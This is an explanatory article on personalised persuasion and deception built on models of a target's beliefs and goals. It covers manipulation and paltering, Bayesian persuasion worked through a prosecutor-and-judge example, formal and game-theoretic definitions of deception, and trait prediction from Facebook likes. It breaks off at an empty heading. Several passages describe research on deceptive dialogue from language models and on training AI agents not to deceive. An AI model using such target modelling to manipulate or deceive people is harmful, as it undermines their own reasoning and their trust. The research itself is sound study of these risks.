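# Personalised persuasion and deception using models of a target's beliefs and goals

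## What it means to persuade with a model of the target

Personalised persuasion is the attempt to change what a particular person, the target, believes or does by choosing messages that suit them. The persuader may be a salesperson, a campaign or a computer program, and works from a target model, which is a picture of what the target believes, knows and wants. People have always formed such pictures of one another, but software can now store the picture and write the message as well. The software that does this best is the large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text until it can write and hold conversations.

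*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a volunteer who is collecting for a hospital charity near a university and gets a passer-by to stop. The volunteer could truthfully say either that donations will fund innovative cancer research or that they will fund specialised hearing equipment for deaf people. The volunteer probably has time to say only one of these, and the passer-by looks like a professor, so the volunteer mentions the research.

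The professor would believe either sentence but cares more about one than the other. Hadoux and colleagues use the word "concern" for something a person wants to keep or bring about, in other words a goal. In their companion example, the concern stays the same but the possible beliefs are opposite. A health adviser wants a student to join a programme for giving up smoking, and the student is reluctant but doesn't explain why. The student may think that quitting will make them eat less and lose too much weight, or that it will make them eat more and gain weight. Reassurance about gaining weight would not help a student who fears losing it.

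What the target already knows also matters. A professor who sits on the hospital's research committee knows about the cancer work, so hearing about it again changes little. A true sentence can persuade someone by informing them only if it is new to them, they believe it, and it bears on something they want. A sentence that works on one professor may fail with another, such as a medievalist with a deaf daughter. The volunteer guesses a person's occupation from their street and their concerns from their occupation, and either guess can be wrong.

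The guess can also be right but useless. If nearly everybody prefers cancer research to hearing equipment, the volunteer would have said the same thing to a plumber. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes more generally that tailoring by group relies on different groups responding differently to the same message, and that researchers dispute how far they do.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

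"Persuasion" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any influence on belief or action that the target could in theory resist, which includes rational persuasion and manipulation but excludes coercion. The wide sense fits the evidence better, because most experiments measure whether a belief changed, not how. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people and calls its outcome "persuasive efficacy" because the measured change could have come from honest arguments, manipulative ones or a mixture.

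Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, and both research teams class it as a special case of manipulation.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation, and the working definition above will misclassify some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three families (manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, as pressure) and gives cases that each family handles badly. Many writers treat manipulation as hidden influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes it as influencing someone "without their full awareness or understanding".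 That definition leaves out a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager hides nothing. Defining manipulation as any influence that isn't rational would include dressing up for a job interview. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) has an example close to the volunteer's work, in which someone prompts a chatbot to guilt-trip a person into giving to charity. This is manipulative because the appeal works on emotion and bypasses deliberation. The same paper adds that charm and peer pressure can manipulate without seeming to bypass reason.

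Tailoring the appeal to the professor doesn't by itself make it manipulative. The claim about research is true and is a reason to give, and the professor can question it or walk on. The professor doesn't know why they heard this fact and not the other, but the reason would be just as good if the volunteer added, "I mention it because you look like an academic." Suppose instead that some of the professor's students are standing nearby, and the volunteer asks loudly whether someone on a professor's salary really can't spare ten pounds. This also uses a model of the target, who wants to look generous in front of students. The question contains no lie and need not cause any false belief, but it works by embarrassment, and most people would call it manipulative.

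Deception doesn't require a lie either. On the traditional definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending them to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause a belief one knows or thinks to be false. A statement can therefore be a lie even if nobody believes it, but deception occurs only if someone is fooled. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. To make John think she hasn't, Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. She had a date with Valentino the night before, so if John concludes that she hasn't seen him, she has deceived him.

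Philosophers call a remark like Mary's a palter. Suppose nearly all the money goes on hearing equipment and a token sum on research. The volunteer palters if they mention only the research so that the professor will think the gift pays for laboratories. Selective disclosure is the broader practice of telling only those true facts that favour the persuader's preferred choice. Whether it deceives depends on what the target comes to believe and whether the persuader intended that belief. A volunteer who leaves out the hearing equipment because there was time for one sentence has not deceived anyone. A good target model helps both the honest volunteer and the palterer, since both need to predict what the professor will conclude.

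Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. An honest method can also lead to a bad result. For example, good reasons can persuade someone to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count harm in the process separately from harm in the outcome. On their account, an attempt at manipulation wrongs the target even if it fails.

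### Three grades of tailoring

A generic message, such as "please support the hospital" said to everyone who passes, uses no information about the individual. Profile-based personalisation fits the message to information the persuader already had, such as the target's age, party, personality scores or probable job as a professor. Microtargeting, the practice that made the consultancy Cambridge Analytica notorious, sends different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. Belief-responsive dialogue fits each reply to what the target says in the conversation. If the professor objects that hospitals waste donations on administration, and the volunteer answers with the charity's accounts, the volunteer may never use the guess about the professor's job.

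Researchers use "personalised" both for messages written from a profile of the target and for dialogue that responds to the target's beliefs, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from this. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain why. A language model then argued against the theory by responding to those reasons. These "personalized dialogues" substantially reduced belief in the theory. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages using data about each reader, and found no statistically significant advantage over untargeted messages. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, group both kinds of study together in their review of earlier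 work and call the evidence mixed. But a null result for messages based on people's demographics doesn't contradict a positive result for dialogue that responds to their reasons.

Better labels would not resolve every difference between the studies' results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* also tested messages matched to a profile, and its participants did find messages that fitted their political ideology more persuasive. It measured ratings of a message and willingness to donate rather than a change of opinion, which may explain part of the difference.

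The grades also overlap somewhat. When Costello and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a single message tailored to what the person had written, the effect persisted. When they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments, the effect shrank substantially. Persuasion may therefore depend on how well the evidence fits the person's own reasons, and dialogue may be only one way to achieve that fit. Pennycook, quoted on MIT Sloan's website, made a similar point about the team's earlier experiments, saying that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

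### From data to message in five steps

Hadoux and colleagues built an automated persuader with a store of arguments and counterarguments, a model of the user, and an engine that uses both to choose the next move. Any such persuader works in five steps, which a street fundraiser completes in a few seconds.

1. Gather data. The volunteer has a street and a first impression. A chatbot may have far more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Claude let users enter their occupation, interests and values, and store memories of them to shape later answers. Since June 2026, Rahman and colleagues report, ChatGPT users have also been able to connect their financial accounts.
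2. Infer the target model. From the street and the impression the volunteer concludes "probably a professor", and from that "probably cares about research". A careful persuader keeps the alternatives open.
3. Predict how each candidate message would change the target's beliefs and actions. What would this person do after hearing about the research, and what after hearing about the equipment? A formal treatment puts probabilities and values on the answers.
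4. Choose a message and write it. Some programs select from a stock of ready-made arguments; a language model can compose a new one. A profile can alter the manner of a message or its argument, and these are not equally useful. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. Fitting the AI's style to their personality did not reliably change the rankings, while fitting the argument to their circumstances and values did.
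5. Update from the reply. In a case from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, someone objects that protest blocks traffic and bothers their friends. The persuading model infers that practical effects weigh more with this person than principles, and changes its argument accordingly.

A generic message is written without inferring anything about the individual. Profile-based personalisation goes from data to message once, while belief-responsive dialogue repeats the process after every reply, using the reply as new data. A mistake at any step can spoil the result. For example, a persuader who knows the target perfectly but misjudges how they will take a sentence may do worse than one who knows nothing about them. A language model can take a profile in its prompt (the instructions it receives) and return a finished message without ever writing down a model of the target, so researchers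 have to test its behaviour to find out what it has inferred.

### Measuring whether a message worked

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, give the groups different messages, or give one group none, and compare the results. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the message. The comparison group is essential because people who give a high rating once tend to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between. In the trial by Costello and colleagues, the comparison group talked to an AI about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs.

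The largest of these trials measure effects in percentage points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is the average rating after a persuasive conversation minus the average in a group that had none, so averages of 60 and 50 would mean an effect of ten points. That effect could mean that everyone shifted by ten points, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other.

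A gain in points also differs from a gain in per cent. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a static 200-word message did, which made it 41% more persuasive, since the message alone moved them by about seven points. In other studies, percentage points measure a share of people. Rahman and colleagues found that tailoring the argument raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. This rise of 24.2 percentage points doesn't measure how far each participant moved.

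In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the AI personal data about the target, including the target's own earlier account of their view, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.22 to 0.64. This is the effect of adding the data to a conversation. It does not measure the value of responding to the individual, because the AI could answer what people said even without the data. The advantage of about three points for conversation is not a pure measure of responsiveness either, because a conversation also lasts longer and has room for more facts.

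*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message, a microtargeted message and two kinds of six-turn conversation. All of them moved opinions, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average, and none of the others clearly beat the generic message. The design could detect differences of two points or more, so it would have missed a gain of 0.43 points but should have detected a gain of three. The two studies therefore disagree about the value of conversation.

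In theory, knowing the target helps a persuader a great deal, yet most large trials find that personal data adds little, and no single kind of evidence can explain why. Formal theory describes what an ideal persuader would gain from a correct model of the target. Prediction tests show whether software can infer real people's beliefs and traits, but not whether those inferences help to persuade them. Built systems show whether the five steps can work together in one program. Controlled games test whether a language model can plan around what another player knows, in a setting where the researchers know the right answer. Only randomised trials measure how much a message changes real people, and most of their participants are paid to pay attention. Records of observed use show who tries this kind of persuasion outside the laboratory, but seldom whether it worked. Detection tests measure whether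 the target, or a program acting for the target, can notice the attempt.

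## Formal theory of persuading a modelled target

Economists and computer scientists usually describe a target by a belief and a utility. The belief, b, assigns a probability to each possible world. The utility, U, assigns a number to each action in each possible world, higher for outcomes the target likes better. The target takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by b.

A message m turns the belief b into a new belief b_m and leaves U as it was. The persuader can't see b or U, so the target model consists of a probability for each combination the target might have. The best message is the m that maximises this sum:

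sum over all (b, U) of P(b, U) × [1 if a target with belief b_m and utility U takes the wanted action, 0 if not]

The persuader imagines saying m to each possible version of the target and adds up the cases where it would work, giving more weight to the likelier versions. Existing systems approximate this sum by searching trees of possible arguments and replies.

Suppose the hospital volunteer thinks there is an 80% chance that a passer-by will give only after hearing about cancer research, and a 20% chance that they will give only after hearing about equipment for deaf people. Mentioning the research works 80% of the time. A volunteer who knew which appeal would work on each passer-by would succeed every time, so perfect knowledge of the target adds 20 percentage points to the success rate. If 99 passers-by in 100 preferred the research, that knowledge would add only one.

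To update from b to b_m using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the target considers how likely the persuader would have been to send this message in each possible world, and shifts belief towards the worlds where the message was more likely. The target therefore needs a view of the persuader, and the persuader's model of the target has to include that view. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write the rule this way in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, then assume a "naïve" listener, who takes any stated fact to be true with a fixed high probability. A suspicious listener would draw a different conclusion from the same sentence.

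### Inferring the target model from behaviour

People reveal something of their beliefs and goals by what they do. Inverse planning is the formal version of reading them off:

P(b, U | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | b, U) × P(b, U)

The last term is what the observer thought beforehand, and the middle term is the probability that a person with that belief and utility would behave this way. Suppose the volunteer thinks a passer-by is equally likely to care about research or not. The passer-by stops to read a poster about it, which 40% of people who care would do and 10% of those who don't. The volunteer's probability that the passer-by cares then rises from 50% to 80%.

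The middle term depends on a theory of how people act. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a common one, in which people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value to the person), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The paper's examples use β = 2, which makes an action worth one unit more about seven times as likely.

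Different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. The student who avoids the stop-smoking programme may fear losing weight or gaining it, and if both fears make avoidance equally likely, watching the student avoid it doesn't help the adviser tell which fear the student has. The same behaviour can also be explained by either a belief or a goal. Someone who walks past the charity may not care about the hospital, or may care and think the charity wastes donations. Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022) report in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* that experiments by the cognitive scientist Chris Baker showed that an observer has to infer beliefs and goals together.

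Real decisions involve many beliefs. Whether a household flees a wildfire depends on how its members see the danger to themselves, their home and others, and even ten yes-or-no beliefs allow 1,024 combinations. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods based on language models for treating beliefs as independent and unchanging. Their program learns how beliefs reinforce or weaken one another, using only what people saw and did. This raised a problem related to the student problem, because the program fitted the data equally well with "believes" and "doesn't believe" swapped. The researchers used a language model to determine from the meaning of the words which was which.

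Anyone who knows that an observer reasons like this can choose behaviour for its effect on the observer. Chandra and colleagues did this with cartoons of a robot and a piece of cheese. A robot that followed the best plan for helping the cheese often looked indifferent to it. The researchers then had a program search for the movements that would most convince a simulated viewer that the robot was helping. In one study, human viewers were nine times as likely to recognise the relationship between the two characters in these animations. The same search method produced a plot twist, in which the robot seems to help by pushing the cheese to the tile the cheese wants, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall.

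An agent can deceive an observer through its conduct alone, without saying anything. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of deception aimed at an observer who infers the agent's goals. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any wrong conclusion, targeted deception leads the observer to a particular wrong goal, and equivocal deception makes a real and a false goal look equally likely. Each kind may make the agent less effective at achieving its real goal, because it chooses its behaviour partly to mislead.

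### The prosecutor and the judge

How much can a persuader achieve against a target who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader wants? Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, answered with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both the prosecutor and the judge begin with a 30% probability of guilt. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 50%. (At exactly 50% the judge is indifferent, and the model lets the prosecutor have the verdict.)

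The prosecutor chooses the investigation, for example which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but must by law report the result in full. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation were perfect, the judge would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

A less accurate investigation does better for the prosecutor. If it incriminates every guilty defendant, and each innocent one with probability q, the chance of an incriminating result is 0.3 + 0.7q. The judge's probability of guilt after such a result is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q), which is at least 0.5 when q is at most 3/7. At q = 3/7, the chance of an incriminating result is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the judge convicts 60% of the time.

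No investigation can make the judge convict more than 60% of the time. Because the judge updates by Bayes' rule, the judge's belief in guilt after the investigation, averaged over the possible results according to their probability, must equal the starting 0.3. If the judge convicts with probability c, and only when the resulting belief is at least 0.5, then c × 0.5 can't exceed 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6.

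Among 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge learns something true from every report but still gets only 70 verdicts right, the same number as by acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern when a firm designs a free trial. The best trial for the firm shows some customers that the product isn't for them and leaves the rest just keen enough to buy, and the firm gets all the benefit.

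The result depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide or change the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this commitment assumption by citing rules that enforce it, such as those requiring prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused and researchers to register drug trials in advance. They also prove that a persuader can't gain more without this commitment than with it. So 60% is the highest conviction rate any prosecutor can get from this judge, provided the judge is as rational as the model assumes.

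### What it is worth to know the judge

The calculation used the target's starting belief of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5. For any threshold above the starting belief, the highest possible conviction rate is the starting belief divided by the threshold. That rate is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% for a lenient judge who convicts at 0.5, and 0.3 / 0.75 = 40% for a strict judge who convicts only at 0.75.

Suppose the court assigns the lenient or the strict judge with equal odds. A prosecutor who knows which judge is sitting can design the investigation for that judge, and wins (60% + 40%) / 2 = 50% of the time. A prosecutor who doesn't know must use the same investigation for both. The one designed for the lenient judge produces an incriminating result 60% of the time, but that result persuades only the lenient judge, so the prosecutor wins 30% of the time. The one designed for the strict judge produces an incriminating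 result 40% of the time and persuades both judges, so the prosecutor wins 40% of the time. Mixing the two designs gives a win rate in between. Knowing which judge is sitting therefore raises the prosecutor's best win rate by ten percentage points.

*Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) points out that one target of unknown type is mathematically the same as a crowd of known types who all hear one public message. On this reading, the two-judge example compares a generic message, which wins 40% of the time, with a personalised one, which wins 50%.

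The ten-point gain assumes that the prosecutor knows the judge's type perfectly. Suppose instead that the prosecutor has a profile that identifies the type correctly 60% of the time. When the profile indicates a lenient judge, designing for a lenient judge wins a conviction in 60% × 60% = 36% of cases, which is worse than the 40% from designing for a strict one. The prosecutor should therefore ignore the profile, even though it is more accurate than a coin toss. The profile helps only when it is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 80% accuracy the average conviction rate is 44%, and at 90% it is 47%. With many kinds of judge instead of two, a weak profile would usually help a little, but a persuader can still predict people better than chance and have no reason to change the message. This is one possible reason why large trials find so little benefit from personal data.

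A confident mistake about the target can be worse than ignorance. A prosecutor who mistakes a strict judge for a lenient one wins no cases, while one who mistakes a lenient judge for a strict one still wins 40% of cases. Robertson finds a similar asymmetry when the judge minds a wrongful conviction more than they value a just verdict. The prosecutor can gain even if the judge minds very much, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate how much.

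Errors about the target's belief are just as damaging. Suppose the judge starts at 20% and the prosecutor wrongly assumes 30%. An incriminating result that was meant to raise the judge's belief in guilt to 50% raises it only to 37%, so the judge always acquits. A prosecutor who knew the judge's starting point would order a more accurate investigation, with q at 1/4, and the judge would convict on every incriminating result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that, under certain conditions, a persuader can benefit from almost every pair of differing starting beliefs, even where persuasion would be useless if both sides agreed. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies the prosecutor's side of the problem, with an experienced judge who knows how often defendants are guilty and a newcomer who doesn't.

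*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) compares a persuader who doesn't know the target's utility with one who does. If the first persuader knows nothing about the utility and there are many possible states of the world, the shortfall can approach 100 percentage points. If the persuader knows only how the target ranks the states, for instance that a buyer prefers higher quality to lower, a well-designed message can keep the shortfall to at most 1/e, or about 37 points, which is still large. Nearly all buyers prefer higher quality, so a seller can use this knowledge in a generic message without profiling each buyer.

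In *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022), the persuader offers the target a menu of ways to receive information, and the target chooses by reporting a type. A lenient judge has a reason to claim to be strict. The investigation designed for a strict judge incriminates only 10 innocent defendants in 100 cases, so a lenient judge who receives it gets 90 verdicts right instead of 70. In this example, no menu gets the prosecutor a conviction rate above 40%. Privacy helps the lenient judge, who loses 20 correct verdicts in 100 when the prosecutor finds out which type of judge is sitting.

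### Formal definitions of deception

The prosecutor reports every result honestly. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) covers persuaders who don't. It separates lying from deception, as philosophers do, and adds a third category, damage. A message deceives if the persuader expects it to leave the target's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would. It damages if another available message would have led the target to a better decision. Deception and damage, unlike lying, can only be identified with a model of the target.

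The volunteer's palter about the research is deceptive under this definition, because mentioning the hearing equipment too would have left the professor better informed. Whether it also does damage depends on what the professor would have done if told about the equipment. Sobel's later talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), offers several definitions of deception and identifies, for each, the kind of preferences for which deception and damage coincide.

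Sobel's definition leaves out intention. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues add it using causal games, which are diagrams of how each player's choices affect the others' choices and payoffs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) explains the definitions with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreating.

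A weak signaller that retreats gives itself away, suffers an attack and scores 1. If it bluffs by defending, it escapes and scores 2. So the signaller always defends, and the target, who is right nine times in ten to see strength in a defence, doesn't attack. The definitions then work as follows:

- The target believes that the signaller is strong if it acts as it would on seeing proof of strength, and would have acted differently on seeing proof of weakness.
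- The signaller intends to prevent the attack if a guarantee of no attack would have made it willing to drop the bluff. It would: a weak signaller safe from attack would retreat and score 3.
- The signaller deceives if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target's belief is false, and the signaller doesn't share it.

This definition depends only on what the players do or would do, so it applies to a program whose inner workings nobody understands. But if the professor would have given the same sum to either cause, the definition implies that the professor has no belief about where the money goes and that the volunteer hasn't deceived them, though most people would disagree.

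Sahbane and colleagues also trained programs not to deceive. One method removed the signaller's influence over the target during training, and in the war game this produced honest behaviour. In a second game, the target had to guess a number that only the signaller could see. The signaller scored when the guess was right, but sometimes it could score more by steering the target to a particular wrong number. Because the signaller could score only by influencing the target, the first method blocked honest communication too and left it unable to learn anything useful. A second method checked each candidate strategy for deception and kept the best honest one. This worked in both games, though they were small enough to check every possible case.

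Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, define deception as requiring a model of the target. Their deceiver, Donald, must have a model of the mind of a questioner, Ivan, and want Ivan to believe something that Donald thinks is false. Misleading Ivan by accident doesn't count. A used-car sale would fit their abstract account. Ivan believes that cars with one previous owner are reliable, and asks whether this car had only one. Donald knows that it had several and is unreliable.

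Donald simulates both answers, admitting to several owners and claiming only one. Only the lie would lead Ivan to conclude that the car is reliable. Before deciding whether to lie, Donald estimates the chance of success by multiplying three numbers: Ivan's trust (0.4 in the worked example), Donald's skill at communicating (0.8) and Donald's confidence in the model of Ivan (0.8). The result is about 0.26, so a cautious Donald, who lies only if the chance is at least 0.75, tells the truth.

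Ivan, however, is a sceptic who believes an answer only if his trust in it is 0.75 or above, and otherwise believes the opposite. When told that the car had several owners, Ivan decides that it had one and is therefore reliable. A reckless Donald would have lied, and Ivan would have rejected the lie. Sarkadi and colleagues call the first outcome "unintended deception", a term that is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires intention. Ivan's rule is extreme. A careful reasoner would believe the opposite of a statement only if the speaker were more likely to say it when it was false than when it was true, and would otherwise give it little or no weight.

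Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception without considering the speaker's intention. After each thing the speaker says, they measure how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth. In one setting, a seller describes a house to a buyer, and they track what the buyer believes about each of its features. An older measure used how much the listener's beliefs had changed, so it would have scored an honest correction as deception. The new measure matched human judgements of deception more closely than the four others they tested. However, it can't distinguish a liar from someone who is sincerely mistaken, and it relies on a language model to estimate what the listener believes.

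### Levels of modelling

Ivan never considers that Donald has a model of Ivan. Researchers describe such differences by levels. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) defines a level −1 agent as one that reacts to events and models nobody. A level-0 agent assumes that others are at level −1 and infers their goals from their behaviour by inverse planning. A level-1 agent assumes that others are at level 0, so it also models their beliefs and how its own actions will change them. In general, an agent at level k models others as being at level k − 1.

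A level-0 buyer values a bicycle at £100 and thinks the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be £50 or £80. The buyer offers £60, expecting that a seller with an £80 minimum would certainly refuse and that one with a £50 minimum would refuse by mistake one time in ten. The seller refuses. By Bayes' rule, the buyer's probability that the minimum is £80 rises from 50% to 91%, and the buyer raises the offer to £80.

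A level-1 seller whose real limit is £50 can foresee this and refuses on purpose, making £30 over the limit instead of £10. The buyer calculates correctly, but from a list of possible sellers that leaves out one who refuses in order to change the buyer's mind, and Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a seller who isn't on the list. Further refusals would only make the buyer more confident in the wrong conclusion. A level-2 buyer includes that seller, expects both kinds of seller to refuse, and so learns nothing from the refusal.

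Adding the missing entry doesn't solve the problem, because another agent can always reason one level deeper. A buyer who could model every possible seller would have to model sellers who model that same buyer, so the buyer's model would have to contain itself. Alon and colleagues conclude that agents at lower levels can't in general make accurate inferences about those above them, though an anomaly detector can help them notice that something is wrong. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* studies this escalation in an evolving population of agents, where deception causes deeper modelling to emerge.

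Deeper reasoning about a target helps a persuader only under certain conditions. If buyer and seller wanted the same outcome, the seller would have no reason to bluff. A seller who misjudges the buyer's level can lose the £10 profit if the buyer walks away after one refusal. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, deeper reasoning gives the prosecutor no advantage over the judge, because the judge already knows how the investigation works and can rely on the report.

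### When the assumptions fail

A persuader who correctly predicts how each target will respond can do at least as well as one who sends everyone the same message, because they can still choose to send everyone that message. This result holds for both rational and irrational targets and needs hardly any of the assumptions, whereas the 60% ceiling depends on them much more heavily.

The prosecutor's best conviction rate depends on the judge updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose the judge moves only half as far as the evidence warrants. To bring this judge to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that would bring a rational judge to 70%, and the best conviction rate falls to 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. If the judge moves twice as far as warranted, the prosecutor needs only evidence that would bring a rational judge to 40%, and the rate rises to 75%. A persuader can gain more from knowing a target's reasoning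 errors than from knowing their beliefs. The overreacting judge convicts 45 innocent defendants in every 100 cases and gets 55 verdicts right, fewer than if they had ignored the evidence. This fits Kamenica and Gentzkow's remark that if persuasion systematically harms its targets, limited rationality may be the reason.

Irrationality also makes the inferred model of the target less accurate. Patrício and Jamshidnejad object that standard inverse planning leaves out emotion, personality and bias. The formula with β allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If the professor gives ten pounds because the volunteer embarrassed them in front of students, an inverse planner that ignores embarrassment will infer that the professor cares about the hospital, and may recommend asking again.

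The embarrassing question also violates the assumption of fixed goals. It tells the professor nothing new about the hospital but makes refusing more unpleasant. Kamenica and Gentzkow would class this as an incentive, because they reserve "persuasion" for changing beliefs. The expected-utility model can accommodate it by letting the message change U as well as b, but then the ceiling no longer applies. A prosecutor who could talk the judge into convicting at a 30% probability of guilt instead of 50% would win every case without any evidence. Whether the target has lost anything also becomes unclear, since the answer may depend on whether one judges by the old goals or the new ones. Patrício and Jamshidnejad assume that goals and emotions can change within minutes, which suggests that the problem is common in conversation.

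The target's awareness of the persuader's motive matters most when nothing guarantees that the message is reliable. For example, a prosecutor might be free to declare every defendant guilty. A naive judge who takes such statements to be true 95% of the time raises the estimated probability of guilt from 30% to 89% and convicts every defendant. A judge who knows that the prosecutor would say this regardless of guilt learns nothing from the statement, so the estimate stays at 30% and the judge convicts nobody.

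Most persuasion falls somewhere between a binding report and a bare assertion. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this with a report that is honest with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the persuader likes. In the original example, the judge will convict as long as no more than 30 of every 60 incriminated defendants are innocent. If the prosecutor can rewrite the report in a fraction r of cases, rewriting alone incriminates 70r innocent people per 100 defendants. Up to r = 3/7, the prosecutor can compensate by ordering a more accurate investigation and still win 60% of the time. Beyond that, the judge can't trust any incriminating report, and the conviction rate drops to zero. Warning a target about the persuader's motive can therefore determine whether a bare assertion persuades them, but have no effect on their response to a report they already knew how to interpret.

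## How accurately software infers beliefs, traits and intentions

In the example of the two judges, a profile didn't help the prosecutor until it was right more than two-thirds of the time. Prediction studies measure how often real profiles are right. Software guesses something about a person, and researchers compare the guess with what the person reports or with what other people conclude from the same data.

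### Traits from Facebook likes

When Facebook users "like" bands, products or causes, they leave a record of their tastes. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the likes of 58,466 American volunteers who had also filled in questionnaires. They reduced each user's likes to 100 numbers, based on which likes tend to occur together, and fitted a statistical formula to predict traits from those numbers. They then tested the formula on users whose data they had not used to fit it.

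For yes-or-no traits, the test measured how often the formula correctly sorted a random pair of people, one from each group. Guessing would sort 50% of pairs correctly. The formula sorted 95% correctly for black and white users, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and only 60% for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21. Sorting a pair is easier than labelling one person. Under standard statistical assumptions, a formula that sorts 85% of pairs correctly would label about 77% of individuals correctly if the two parties were equally common.

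The likes that predicted a trait often had no obvious connection to it. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, and users who liked curly fries tended to score higher on an intelligence test. A user who wanted to hide a trait would therefore not know which likes to remove.

Personality was harder to predict. Psychologists usually score it on five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The study measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means predictions and true scores are unrelated and 1 means they line up perfectly. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three. If scores follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.40 place a person on the correct side of the average 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

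*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a program's predictions from Facebook likes with the ratings of friends, who filled in a short personality questionnaire about the person. The program's predictions correlated at 0.56 with the person's own ratings, and the friends' ratings at 0.49. The program needed about 10 likes to match a colleague, 70 to match a friend and 300 to match a spouse. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the researchers had fitted it to predict scores on that questionnaire, while the friends had no training. A friend may also know things that no personality questionnaire covers, such as whether the person is short of money.

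A correlation of 0.56 puts a person on the correct side of the average about 69% of the time. A profile with that accuracy would raise the prosecutor's conviction rate from 40% to 40.7%, when the largest possible gain is ten points. A program can therefore judge personality better than a person's friends can and still help a persuader very little. However, real targets differ in more ways than the two judges do, and researchers have since run trials of messages matched to traits inferred in this way.

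### Attributes from ordinary text

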